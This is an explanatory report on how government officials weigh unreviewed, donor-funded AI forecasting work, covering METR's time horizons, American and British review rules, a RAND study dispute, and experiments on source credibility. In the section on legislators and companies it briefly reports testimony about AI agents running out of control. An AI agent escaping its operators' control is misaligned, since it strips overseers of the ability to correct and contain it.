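# How Officials Judge the Credibility of Philanthropy-Funded AI Forecasting Research That Has Not Been Peer Reviewed

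## The forecasting groups and the officials who read them

Forecasting groups are small organisations that measure or predict progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from outside government, universities and AI companies. A few of them, including Epoch AI, METR, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute, produce much of the public evidence on how fast AI is advancing. Between them they estimate how much computing power companies put into new models, test what the models can do, poll experts and publish dated predictions. Civil servants, regulators and legislators read the results, and some governments pay for further work. Gifts and grants from private donors and foundations cover most of the cost.

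Most philanthropy-funded AI forecasting research is grey literature, meaning reports, datasets, preprints and web articles published outside journals and academic presses. Little of it is peer reviewed, or assessed by independent specialists before publication, so officials who want to use it have to find other ways to judge how credible it is.

### The groups

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models. Their 2022 paper on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, was successful enough that they set up an organisation, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It had 13 staff by the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, and the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, more recently listed 34. Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives amounts for roughly $50 million in donations. About $48 million of that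 came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total excludes gifts under $70,000 and consulting income. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a typical estimate, from November 2026, that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI says it makes no policy recommendations.

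METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate body in December 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. Its donors are more varied than Epoch AI's. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, gave the first large sum, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute have also contributed. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses the free model access they provide. Its best-known product is the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete.

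The AI Futures Project is smaller, with a team of seven. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after resigning in April 2024 from OpenAI, where he had worked on governance. Wikiwand's *AI Futures Project* dates the founding to October 2024 in one place and to 2025 in another. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, whom the group does not name. It became known for *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years of AI development. A later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates its recommendations to American policymakers, so the group, unlike Epoch AI, both predicts and advises.

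The Forecasting Research Institute was founded in 2022. Its president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions. In its 2024 tax filing, republished by the nonprofit-finance website Siviq, the institute reported eight full-time employees, more than 20 outside collaborators and revenue of $3.1 million, nearly all of it from contributions. The only funder the institute names in *Advancing the science of forecasting* is Coefficient Giving, which closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but still makes forecasting grants through other programmes. The institute's main product on AI is a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

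The Forecasting Research Institute announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many of its members and donors prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. Some critics of the forecasting groups point to such links to the movement.

### Measurements, trends, opinions and scenarios

The groups make four kinds of claim, and a check that works for one kind is of little use for another. Officials often receive all four labelled simply as forecasts.

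METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length, t. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success, the curve has the form log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t, so success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p equals one half, where log t = a/b, and the 80% horizon is shorter.

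The time horizon is easy to misread as the time an agent can work alone. It is measured by how long a person would take, and agents usually finish faster. It also does not mean that an agent has even odds on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

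Other people can test a measurement by redoing it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D had become harder to measure. Figures for training compute are estimates when the developer doesn't disclose the number, and they are no more accurate than the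 guesses about hardware and training time used to produce them.

Extrapolating a measured trend assumes that the past pattern will hold. METR's *Why donate?* puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about seven months over six years, while the Longterm Wiki cites a faster pace of four months for 2024 and 2025. Getting from a one-hour horizon to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, takes a little over seven doublings, which is more than four years at the slower pace and about two and a half at the faster. The forecast therefore depends on which stretch of the curve one extends. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but it concedes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. Past data cannot settle when growth will slow, so an official has to ask what drives the trend and how accurate earlier extrapolations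 were.

To judge collected opinion, officials need to know who answered and exactly what they were asked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI model would manage eight-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Anyone can later check these forecasts against METR's figures. The question on artificial general intelligence was less direct, because panellists had to predict whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so when. The median expert put the probability at 80% and gave 2050 as the year if it happens. This is a forecast of expert opinion, and an official would be wrong to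 read it as a forecast of the technology.

Scenarios are the hardest to test. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote their story one period at a time, threw the first version away and began again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They described their goal as "predictive accuracy" and wrote two endings. But a scenario can be sensible at every step and still almost certainly wrong as a whole. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, all ten happen only about 11% of the time. The title also caused trouble. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, while its median dates, the ones with even odds on either side, were somewhat later. Officials can usefully pull out the quantitative claims, date them and check them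 one by one, and treat the rest the way a defence ministry treats a war game.

### The readers

Analysts in ministries and agencies decide whether a figure goes into a briefing and what caveat goes with it. They are the readers most likely to open the data.

Regulators have to write rules and defend them against companies that dislike them. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so someone has to estimate which models exceed that threshold. Epoch AI gives calculating how many developers a given threshold would cover as an example of the work it will do for policymakers. The European AI Office has paid Epoch AI for technical consultations and METR for help assessing loss-of-control risks.

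Legislators and their staff choose witnesses and decide whether a problem needs a law this year, and they may hear the evidence in only a few minutes of testimony. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), the AI Futures Project's director, records telling a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he would guess there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. He also recommended stricter transparency rules and shifting computing power away from that goal. The senators heard his forecast and his policy advice in the same five minutes and had to separate the two themselves.

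Ministers usually rely on somebody else's summary when deciding whether to spend money and political capital now or wait. METR's chart reaches them this way. The commentator foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that governments commissioned. The summary a minister reads may give the number without the warning about 16 hours.

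Governments accept these difficulties because the alternatives are slow or closed. A post under EA Forum's *Forecasting and estimation* says the traditional process at economics journals takes "six months to six years". Its writers run a rival system of public evaluation and have reason to emphasize the delay, but even six months is a long time in this field. Between November 2025 and April 2026, METR posted results for four successive OpenAI models. The AI companies know more than anyone but release little of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the group unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they rested on redacted material, but officials outside the company have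 to take that material on trust. Kokotajlo complained to the senators that after several incidents of AI agents running out of control, METR had been able to investigate only one, with six days on the premises.

### Credibility, accuracy, relevance and legitimacy

Officials may trust research in one respect and not in another. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues concluded that scientific advice on environment and development influences decision-makers when they find it credible (the evidence and arguments are technically adequate), salient (it bears on the decision at hand) and legitimate (the people who produced it were fair to opposing interests and values). Efforts to improve one of these often weaken another. For example, excluding every interested party from a panel may make it look more rigorous to scientists but less fair to those excluded.

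Salience means relevance, and METR's own cautions show how accurate research can lack it. METR tests AI on self-contained tasks and compares it with people who are new to the project, so it cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. A labour ministry could correctly believe the number and still learn little about jobs. Research can also lack legitimacy, as when a company or political party accepts a group's calculations but objects to who paid for them or who was not consulted.

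Cash and colleagues were explaining influence, so their scheme leaves out accuracy, which is how well a source's claims match what happens. Credibility is how far a reader believes the source. An official in 2026 cannot yet check the accuracy of a forecast about 2030. Peer review, a familiar name, published data, earlier predictions, the funding source and agreement with other sources all serve as substitutes for that check, and any of them can make a source more credible without showing that it is accurate.

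### Evidence on how officials judge

There are three kinds of evidence on how officials use these stand-ins. Agencies publish rules on the quality of information, but the rules don't show whether staff follow them under a deadline. Researchers run experiments in which officials read the same text attributed to different names. These isolate the effect of the name, but the choices are hypothetical and the participants are only the officials who agreed to take part. Hearings, citations and speeches record what officials say in public. They are an unreliable measure of influence, because a minister may cite a forecast that supports a decision already made, and an agency may read one closely without ever citing it.

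Officials leave no record of most of their credibility judgements. An analyst who drops a figure from a briefing because the funder looks awkward seldom writes down the reason. Paid work can also go unpublished. Epoch AI tries to publish its work for clients, but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

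## Peer review and what officials accept in its place

Government rules cover peer review in more detail than any other way of checking accuracy, but most of those rules apply to what an agency publishes under its own name. An official who only wants to read a forecast or include it in an internal memo faces few formal obstacles.

### The American rules

The Information Quality Act of 2000 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and regulations, to write guidelines on the quality of the information agencies release. Under OMB's 2002 guidelines, an agency may presume that results are objective enough if independent outside experts have formally peer reviewed them, though a challenger can overturn the presumption with persuasive evidence. For information likely to influence important decisions, agencies must also disclose enough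 about the data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results.

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) added more detailed duties. It requires agencies to have "influential scientific information" peer reviewed before they release it. Information is influential if the agency can reasonably expect it to have "a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions". The 2003 draft was much broader. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, it defined the information in question as any scientific or technical study that regulators, from local to international, might use.

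The final bulletin covers a study from a nonprofit, company or university only when an agency plans to release it as part of its own official position and the release would be influential. Suppose the Commerce Department used Epoch AI's data to state, in support of a new rule, that twelve companies had trained models above a computing threshold. The department would have to make sure that specialists had adequately reviewed the evidence, whoever had gathered it. If an analyst put the same number in a memo to the commerce secretary, it would not need review, because the bulletin exempts material that stays within government. It also exempts web links to other people's work and opinions that the agency clearly presents as opinions. Agencies can also skip review for some national security and foreign affairs releases, where it would interfere with secrecy or speed, and for urgent health and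 safety information. Much of what the government reads about AI is exempt for one of these reasons.

Stricter rules apply to a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or precedent-setting. An official US assessment of when AI will automate AI research would surely qualify. The agency would have to name the reviewers, give them the background they need to understand the data and assumptions, and publish both their report and its reply. With rare exceptions, it could not use its own scientists as reviewers.

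OMB doesn't automatically accept a journal's approval as adequate review. Journals vary greatly in how closely they review articles, and their reviewers often don't see the underlying data or models, so an agency may decide that a published article needs further review. Agencies generally presume, however, that the main findings of National Academy of Sciences reports have been adequately reviewed. An agency can also hire a respected outside body to do an assessment. OMB gives the example of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry.

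The agency is therefore responsible for arranging a review, and a forecasting group breaks no rule by publishing without one. But the group is still at a disadvantage, because an official with a deadline has good reason to choose a source that someone else has already reviewed over one that would require recruiting reviewers.

### The Gold Standard Science order

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed in May 2025, lists nine attributes that federal science should have. It applies to employees who use scientific information as well as those who produce it, so it covers outside research that informs an agency's decision. In June Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued guidance to agencies, which had 60 days to report publicly on what they were doing, according to the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science*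 (2025).

| Attribute | What it means for AI forecasting research |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Others can get the same result. They can do this for a measured time horizon; for a survey they can only ask again. |
| Transparent | The group publishes its data, assumptions and models. |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | The group gives ranges and says where its method breaks down, as METR did for horizons above 16 hours. |
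| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | Machine-learning specialists work with, for example, statisticians and economists. |
| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Authors test alternatives to their own model, such as a curve that flattens. |
| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | The forecast has a date and an outcome that would prove it wrong. Most of a scenario does not. |
| Subject to unbiased peer review | Most of the groups' work fails. |
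| Accepting of negative results as positive outcomes | The group publishes findings of no progress or no danger. Outsiders can't easily tell if it has held any back. |
| Without conflicts of interest | Read strictly, this rules out AI companies' own research and many academics with company grants. |

Agencies don't all use "replicable" and "reproducible" in the same way. The Treasury Department's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* begins its list with "replicable", where the order has "reproducible". *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the plan of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a finding as replicable if the same methods give the same result, and reproducible if independent researchers confirm it by several methods. Fithian's recalculation of METR's time horizons, which used a different statistical model, is closer to NIH's test for reproducibility.

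Lack of peer review alone doesn't disqualify a study. Employees must weigh all the evidence by its quality and relevance, and the order lists peer review as one factor alongside study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, and the transparency and reliability of the data. A well-documented but unreviewed time-horizon estimate could reasonably outweigh a peer-reviewed article about two-year-old models.

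Under the order, employees must be open about how likely a scenario is, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. Trump's examples were a worst-case projection of the right whale population and a climate pathway that assumed implausible amounts of coal. A critic of *AI 2027* could cite this rule against any agency that planned around its scenario. A defender could answer that preparing for a disaster makes unlikely scenarios pertinent, and the order contains no test for deciding between these arguments. Agency heads also have sole discretion over whether the order applies to military, foreign and national security matters, and officials often treat AI as one of these.

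The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential information, but only what they possess and can lawfully release. If an agency relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic, it could not publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted, because it would have no copy.

Political appointees oversee compliance. The American Institute of Physics quoted a critic who objected that Kratsios's guidance did not emphasize protecting science from political influence, the main reason agencies had adopted scientific integrity policies. Kratsios has defended the arrangement as democratic, arguing that appointees represent the taxpayers who pay for the research.

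People can disagree about whether a review was unbiased, as they did over the climate science chapter in a reference book for judges. The Office of Rep. Burlison's *Letter to Secretary Duffy and Director Vought* says that the chapter violated Gold Standard Science because no scientists with differing views on climate had given it a fully independent, meaningful review. The people who wrote the chapter called its review "extensive and rigorous", AIP reported. The Federal Judicial Center withdrew the chapter, but the National Academies, which also worked on the book, kept it online. OMB presumes that National Academies reports are adequately reviewed. Yet in 2026 the leaders of the House Science Committee questioned the transparency, balance and independence of a National Academies study of greenhouse gases, according to the committee's *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse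 Gas Study*. A forecasting group that got its work refereed would satisfy the rule, but a politician who disliked the result could still ask who had chosen the referees.

The White House itself is ambivalent about peer review. In May 2026, OMB proposed a rule on grants under which reviewers' advice could not be "routinely deferred to" (Physics Today, *FYI science policy news*, 2026). In July, the administration proposed moving billions of dollars away from what Collins (2026), in *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding*, called "slow consensus peer review". Both proposals concern who gets money for future research and don't change the rules on checking finished work.

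### The British guidance

The British government has no equivalent of OMB's bulletin. It relies on guidance for its analysts, and three documents matter most here.

The 2020 edition of the Magenta Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluating policies, tells departments to make evaluations useful, credible, robust and proportionate to the stakes. It treats outside review as one way to make an evaluation credible, and it does not forbid analysts to use grey literature. It deals mostly with finding out whether a policy worked, so it helps only indirectly with judging a forecast.

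The Treasury first published the Aqua Book, its guidance on the quality of analysis and models, in 2015, after errors in the government's modelling contributed to the collapse of a major rail franchise award. The Aqua Book says that analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about uncertainty and robust. Analysts should check both that a model does its calculations correctly (verification) and that it suits the question (validation). METR's time horizon, for example, might pass the first check but fail the second if a ministry used it to predict unemployment. External peer review is one of several checks, along with testing by the developer, internal review and audit, and riskier decisions call for more checking. A department that adopts an outside group's model has to satisfy itself on these points, whether or not a journal has published the model.

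Guidance on rapid evidence assessments, which are quick but systematic reviews of what is known on a question, is the most open to grey literature. A 2015 guide produced for the environment department and its partners advises reviewers to look for it, partly because journals favour striking results and a search limited to them would be skewed. Reviewers then appraise each item for its relevance and the robustness of its method. An Epoch AI dataset would be appraised in the same way as a journal article and could be rated higher. This approach depends on having someone in the department who can tell a robust method from a poor one, and such people are scarce for AI forecasts.

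### The House Science Committee and RAND

The best-documented case of American officials objecting to unreviewed AI research concerns AI safety research as a whole, which includes forecasting. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to Laurie Locascio, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside researchers.

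Part of their complaint was about procedure. A news story on the letter, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, reported that NIST staff had told the committee's staff on 2 November that the agency planned to give grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

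In the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the members describe the field's findings as "often self-referential" and say they lack the improvement that comes from answering expert critics. They also complained that researchers disagreed on basic definitions, were secretive and failed to provide evidence for their claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that they asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award the money. They wanted anyone who received federal money for AI safety to meet the same standards as other federally funded scientists, but they did not ask NIST to ignore unreviewed work. They accepted that good tests might take years to develop.

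In a footnote, they cited a RAND report as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. The report examined whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. RAND is a large think tank that works mainly for the US government. According to the news story, it was also one of the two groups in line for a grant, and it had recently taken money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

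A RAND spokeswoman disputed the committee's account in an updated version of the story *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), saying that the report had gone through RAND's usual quality assurance, including peer review, and that the studies it cited had also been reviewed.

The two sides meant different things by peer review. The committee's footnote referred to academic peer review, in which a journal or conference picks the reviewers and can reject the paper. RAND runs its own reviews and says its reviewers are experts from inside and outside the organisation. They apply RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*. OMB defines peer review as the review of a draft by specialists who did not help produce it, and RAND's process can meet that definition.

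RAND published the final results in January 2024 and named the reviewers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) lists three peer reviewers: a RAND research director, an adjunct RAND researcher working at a social media company, and a former Pentagon testing chief with a post at a different institute. A Georgetown professor who was also a RAND adjunct gave a detailed review as well. Most journals don't name their reviewers, so RAND was more open in that respect, but three of these four experts had ties to RAND, and RAND did not print their comments. The spokeswoman's claim about the cited studies would not hold for this final version, because its references include preprints, newspaper articles and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4.

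Mouton and colleagues gave 12 teams up to seven weeks to plan an attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well, then added three teams with different skills. Eight experts scored the plans. Scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a chatbot, though the researchers conceded that differences between teams probably mattered more than chatbot access. Peer reviewers could point out that 15 teams were too few to detect a modest effect, but they could not extend the finding beyond the models of summer 2023, and the researchers warned that it might not last.

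In February 2024, Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* cited the committee's critical letter in telling NIST that AI safety tools, and claims about AI itself, lacked scientific validity.

### "Not peer reviewed, therefore not to be relied on"

The committee did not put it this bluntly, but officials and critics often treat a missing review as enough reason to set a study aside. Spelled out, the argument runs:

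1. No independent specialist has reviewed this research.
2. Review by independent specialists catches errors that authors miss.
3. The official has no other check that would do the job as well.
4. Officials should not rely on research if nobody qualified has looked for its errors.
5. So officials should not rely on this research.

As RAND's case shows, it can be hard to tell whether research has been reviewed, and a single group may publish both reviewed and unreviewed work. Epoch AI's 2022 paper on training compute appeared at a refereed conference, but the group posts most of its data updates directly on its website. An official therefore has to ask whether the particular claim was reviewed.

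Peer review catches errors, though fewer than many officials suppose. In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to the journal's reviewers, who spotted two on average. According to OMB, reviewers usually look for unclear hypotheses, poor design, weak data collection, and conclusions that don't follow from the analysis, but a forecast can avoid all of these and still be wrong.

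Whether officials have a better check depends on what they are reading, so the claim that they have none is the weakest premise. They can recompute a measurement or score an old prediction against what happened, and they can sometimes commission their own review.

Whether the last premise holds depends on what "rely" means. An official who declares in a regulation that a fact is true relies on it more heavily than one who tells a minister that some forecasters expect something and notes who they are. OMB's exemptions make nearly the same distinction. An official who ignores a forecast must still plan on some other assumption, such as AI staying roughly as capable as it is now, and usually nobody has reviewed that assumption either.

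### A dataset, a trend line and a scenario

A referee could usefully examine how Epoch AI turns evidence about a data centre into an estimate of its computing capacity, but the review would cover only the method used at the time, not entries added to the dataset later. OMB accepts a similar limit for the government's own statistics, exempting routine releases such as unemployment rates from its peer review rules. Statistical agencies earn that trust through long-standing methods and legal protections that Epoch AI doesn't have. An official can partly make up for this by checking entries against their sources. Where that is possible, the lack of peer review is a poor reason to reject the dataset.

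Peer review is more useful for a trend line. METR's time horizons depend on statistical choices, and a specialist can find faults in them that a policy analyst would miss. A good referee might have raised Fithian's finding about the difficulty of short tasks before publication. But referees have no special knowledge of whether the trend will continue. At most, they could insist that METR separate the measured part of the line from the extrapolated part. An official with only a reviewed trend line therefore has good grounds to trust the measurements but still needs another basis for the forecast.

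Peer review has the least to offer for a scenario such as *AI 2027*. Its authors collected outside comments, but they chose whom to ask, and none of the commenters could stop publication. A journal could have picked the reviewers itself, and they could have checked the models behind the dates or asked for a probability on each step. Beyond that, the reviewers would have had little to apply except their own opinions of what will happen, which are also forecasts. Officials shouldn't treat the story as a prediction to plan around, but the lack of peer review is the wrong reason, since the story would still be a long chain of uncertain steps if a journal had published it.

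### Speed, weak refereeing and public criticism

Defenders of the forecasting groups usually reply that journals are too slow to keep up with new models. Waiting does have drawbacks, but that doesn't make an unreviewed figure right, and some forms of review are faster than journals. OMB notes that letters from several experts usually take less time than a panel, and it lets agencies postpone some reviews until after an urgent release. Its exemption for urgent health findings could also be a model for AI measurements. It lets agencies release results from a new clinical trial without further review if experts adequately reviewed the trial before it began. METR could similarly have specialists review its tasks and statistics once, in advance, and then post each new model's result within days. The argument from speed is therefore weaker for series that repeat the same method than for one-off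 reports.

Others reply that peer review in machine learning isn't worth much. Most of the field's papers go to conferences, which must judge thousands of submissions in a few months. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of what the other accepted. A repeat in 2021, with 882 papers, gave similar results. An official should therefore give a paper little extra credit for being accepted by a conference. But the experiments measured agreement on acceptance, which depends on novelty and importance as well as correctness. Two committees could disagree about whether a paper was interesting and still both notice that its statistics were wrong. And if conference review is weak, that reduces the advantage of reviewed papers without providing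 any evidence in favour of unreviewed ones.

The most serious reply is that the groups' work is reviewed in public after publication, by anyone who wants to. Fithian's paper is one such review. In June 2025 a critic writing under the name titotal published a long attack on the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, and the forecasters accepted some of the points. Few journal articles get that much scrutiny. But people in Washington had already read the scenario by the time the critique appeared two months later, and a briefing written in April would not have included the critique. Critics are also drawn to famous scenarios, while an obscure spreadsheet that feeds into a regulation may attract none, and an official can't tell whether silence means that experts found no fault or never looked. OMB refuses to accept public comment as a substitute for peer review for much the same reason, noting that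 the people who know most about a subject may not comment. The House members' complaint about self-referential findings applies here too, since many of the people who read AI forecasts closely enough to criticise them share the forecasters' friends and assumptions. An official can reduce these problems by looking for a named critic from outside the group's circle, reading what the critic said about the figure in question, and checking whether the group changed that figure.

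## Experiments on whom officials believe

Officials may trust a university study more than a think tank's report because of the name on it or because the study is better. Records of what officials cite can't separate these explanations, because good work and respected names often go together. Researchers therefore print one text under different names and randomly assign which name each official sees. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in experience, politics and knowledge of the subject. If the groups' judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the name must have caused the difference, which is called the source effect.

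Some experiments measure how officials rate a text, and others measure whether they act on it. Ratings are easier to collect, but officials lose nothing by rating carelessly. Actions matter more, though an official can believe a study and still not act on it.

### Canadian public servants

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, measured how a text's source affected its credibility among policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia. The analysts read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples lower their tax by dividing their income between them. Academics had written some of the texts, and think tanks or advocacy groups that do research had written the rest. Half of the analysts saw the true authors, and Doberstein randomly reassigned the names for the other half. The analysts rated each text on a four-step scale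 from "not credible at all" to "very credible".

*Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein's account of the results in Public Health Post, gives two examples. The first is a report on the effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a prolific think tank on the right. Under its real name, the report got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts. When analysts thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. The second is an article by Toronto economists, whose odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when it was attributed to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank on the left.

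A change in odds looks larger than the same change in percentage points. Suppose 40% of analysts would call a report at least somewhat credible under a think tank's name. The odds are 40 to 60, and multiplying them by four raises the share to about 73%. If 80% would say the same of a report under a university's name, a 68% fall in the odds lowers the share to about 56%. These starting shares are invented, but they show that a change of name could turn a report most analysts doubt into one most accept.

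Across all the texts, analysts gave academic research the most credit, think tanks less and advocacy groups the least. Doberstein then repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. The experiments in the four provinces included 701 analysts in total, according to his conference paper *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016). *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), which covers the three later provinces, confirms the ranking and the British Columbia finding that analysts gave much less credit to sources they saw as more ideological. The replication used a larger sample and randomized the texts further, which makes a fluke unlikely. But the same researcher ran it in the same country, and in every province he surveyed analysts without checking which reports they put in their briefings.

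Doberstein told UBC Okanagan News (*Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016) that many public servants were taking shortcuts and "giving academics a free pass". Academics have biases too, and they can leave null results unpublished. Yet he thinks most think tank reports are advocacy, and that it would be worse for officials to treat them as primary research. He concludes that analysts are right to sort reports by source but do it too strongly.

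A simple model of learning helps to show what "too strongly" would mean. If an official's own estimate is m and a study's estimate is s, the official should believe (1 − w)m + ws after reading the study, where w is the weight the study deserves. If V is the variance of the official's own uncertainty and E the variance of the study's likely error, then w = V / (V + E). When the two variances are equal, the weight is one half. If the official has good reason to think that a think tank's errors have three times that variance, the weight drops to a quarter. Some source effect is therefore reasonable, and the right size depends on how much less accurate the source is. Doberstein's design could not settle that, because nobody scored the texts for accuracy. Officials who mark down a forecasting group have the same problem, because they need to know whether its forecasts are worse than a university's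 and by how much.

### The Spanish think tanks

*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that measured what Spanish local politicians did, with mayors and tourism councillors receiving an email about a published experiment. In that experiment, economists improved the Wikipedia pages of some Spanish towns, for instance by adding photographs and details of local festivals, and overnight stays rose by 9%. The email suggested that the recipients do the same for their own town.

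The sample was 5,678 municipalities with some tourism. García-Hombrados and colleagues divided them at random into six groups of about 950. One group heard nothing. The other five got the findings from one of these senders:

- a think tank on the same side of politics as the town's government
- a think tank on the opposite side
- a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), which has no obvious place in Spanish politics
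- a newspaper on the same side
- a newspaper on the opposite side

The think tanks were FAES on the right and Fundación Alternativas on the left, and the newspapers were El Mundo and Eldiario.es. The three policy briefs had identical wording, as did the two newspaper articles. Every email came from the account of one small tourism research centre, so recipients learned the source of the brief or article only after opening the email.

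The researchers then tracked each town's Spanish Wikipedia page from late May to the end of December 2022. Two people who did not know which group a town was in judged whether each edit matched the advice, and a third settled disagreements. Before releasing the results, the team asked 84 researchers from 53 universities to predict them.

| Who sent the findings | Towns that made a recommended change | What the 84 researchers predicted |
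|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6% | 14% |
| Think tank or newspaper on the opposite side | 2.9% | 21% |
| LSE professor | 3.5% | 28% |
| Think tank or newspaper on the same side | 4.2% | 34% |

The researchers who made predictions got the order right but the level badly wrong. Adoption rose by more than 65% when the sender's ideology matched the town government's, and did not rise detectably when the sender's ideology was opposed. Newspapers and think tanks were equally effective as senders. The trial first appeared as a discussion paper. *Ideological alignment and evidence-based policy adoption* (Garcia-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues 2026), the version published in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026, also puts the increase at 65%.

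The effect was smaller than it sounds as a percentage. In a group of 950 towns, it is the difference between about 24 and about 40 editing their pages. If the sender's ideology made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred. The estimate for opposing senders is imprecise, ranging from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the gain from a friendly sender. The evidence for a difference between friendly and opposing senders is firmer, with a p-value of 0.02. The LSE professor's result falls between those two and is not reliably different from either.

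The study was peer-reviewed, and every email told recipients that a prominent international journal had published it. This did not noticeably help an opposing sender, so a forecasting group that published in a journal could still face readers who discount the work because of who sent it.

García-Hombrados and colleagues also tried to find out where the message failed. Recipients clicked through to the full text about equally often whoever had sent it, so they were not refusing to read their opponents. To test whether the source affected belief, the team ran a separate survey experiment in 2023 with 1,600 local policymakers, about a tenth of those invited. Participants first estimated the effects of a policy that sounded beneficial. They then read a statement from a friendly, opposing or neutral think tank that published research had found the policy harmful. Those who heard this from a friendly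 or neutral think tank changed their minds much more than those who heard it from an opponent.

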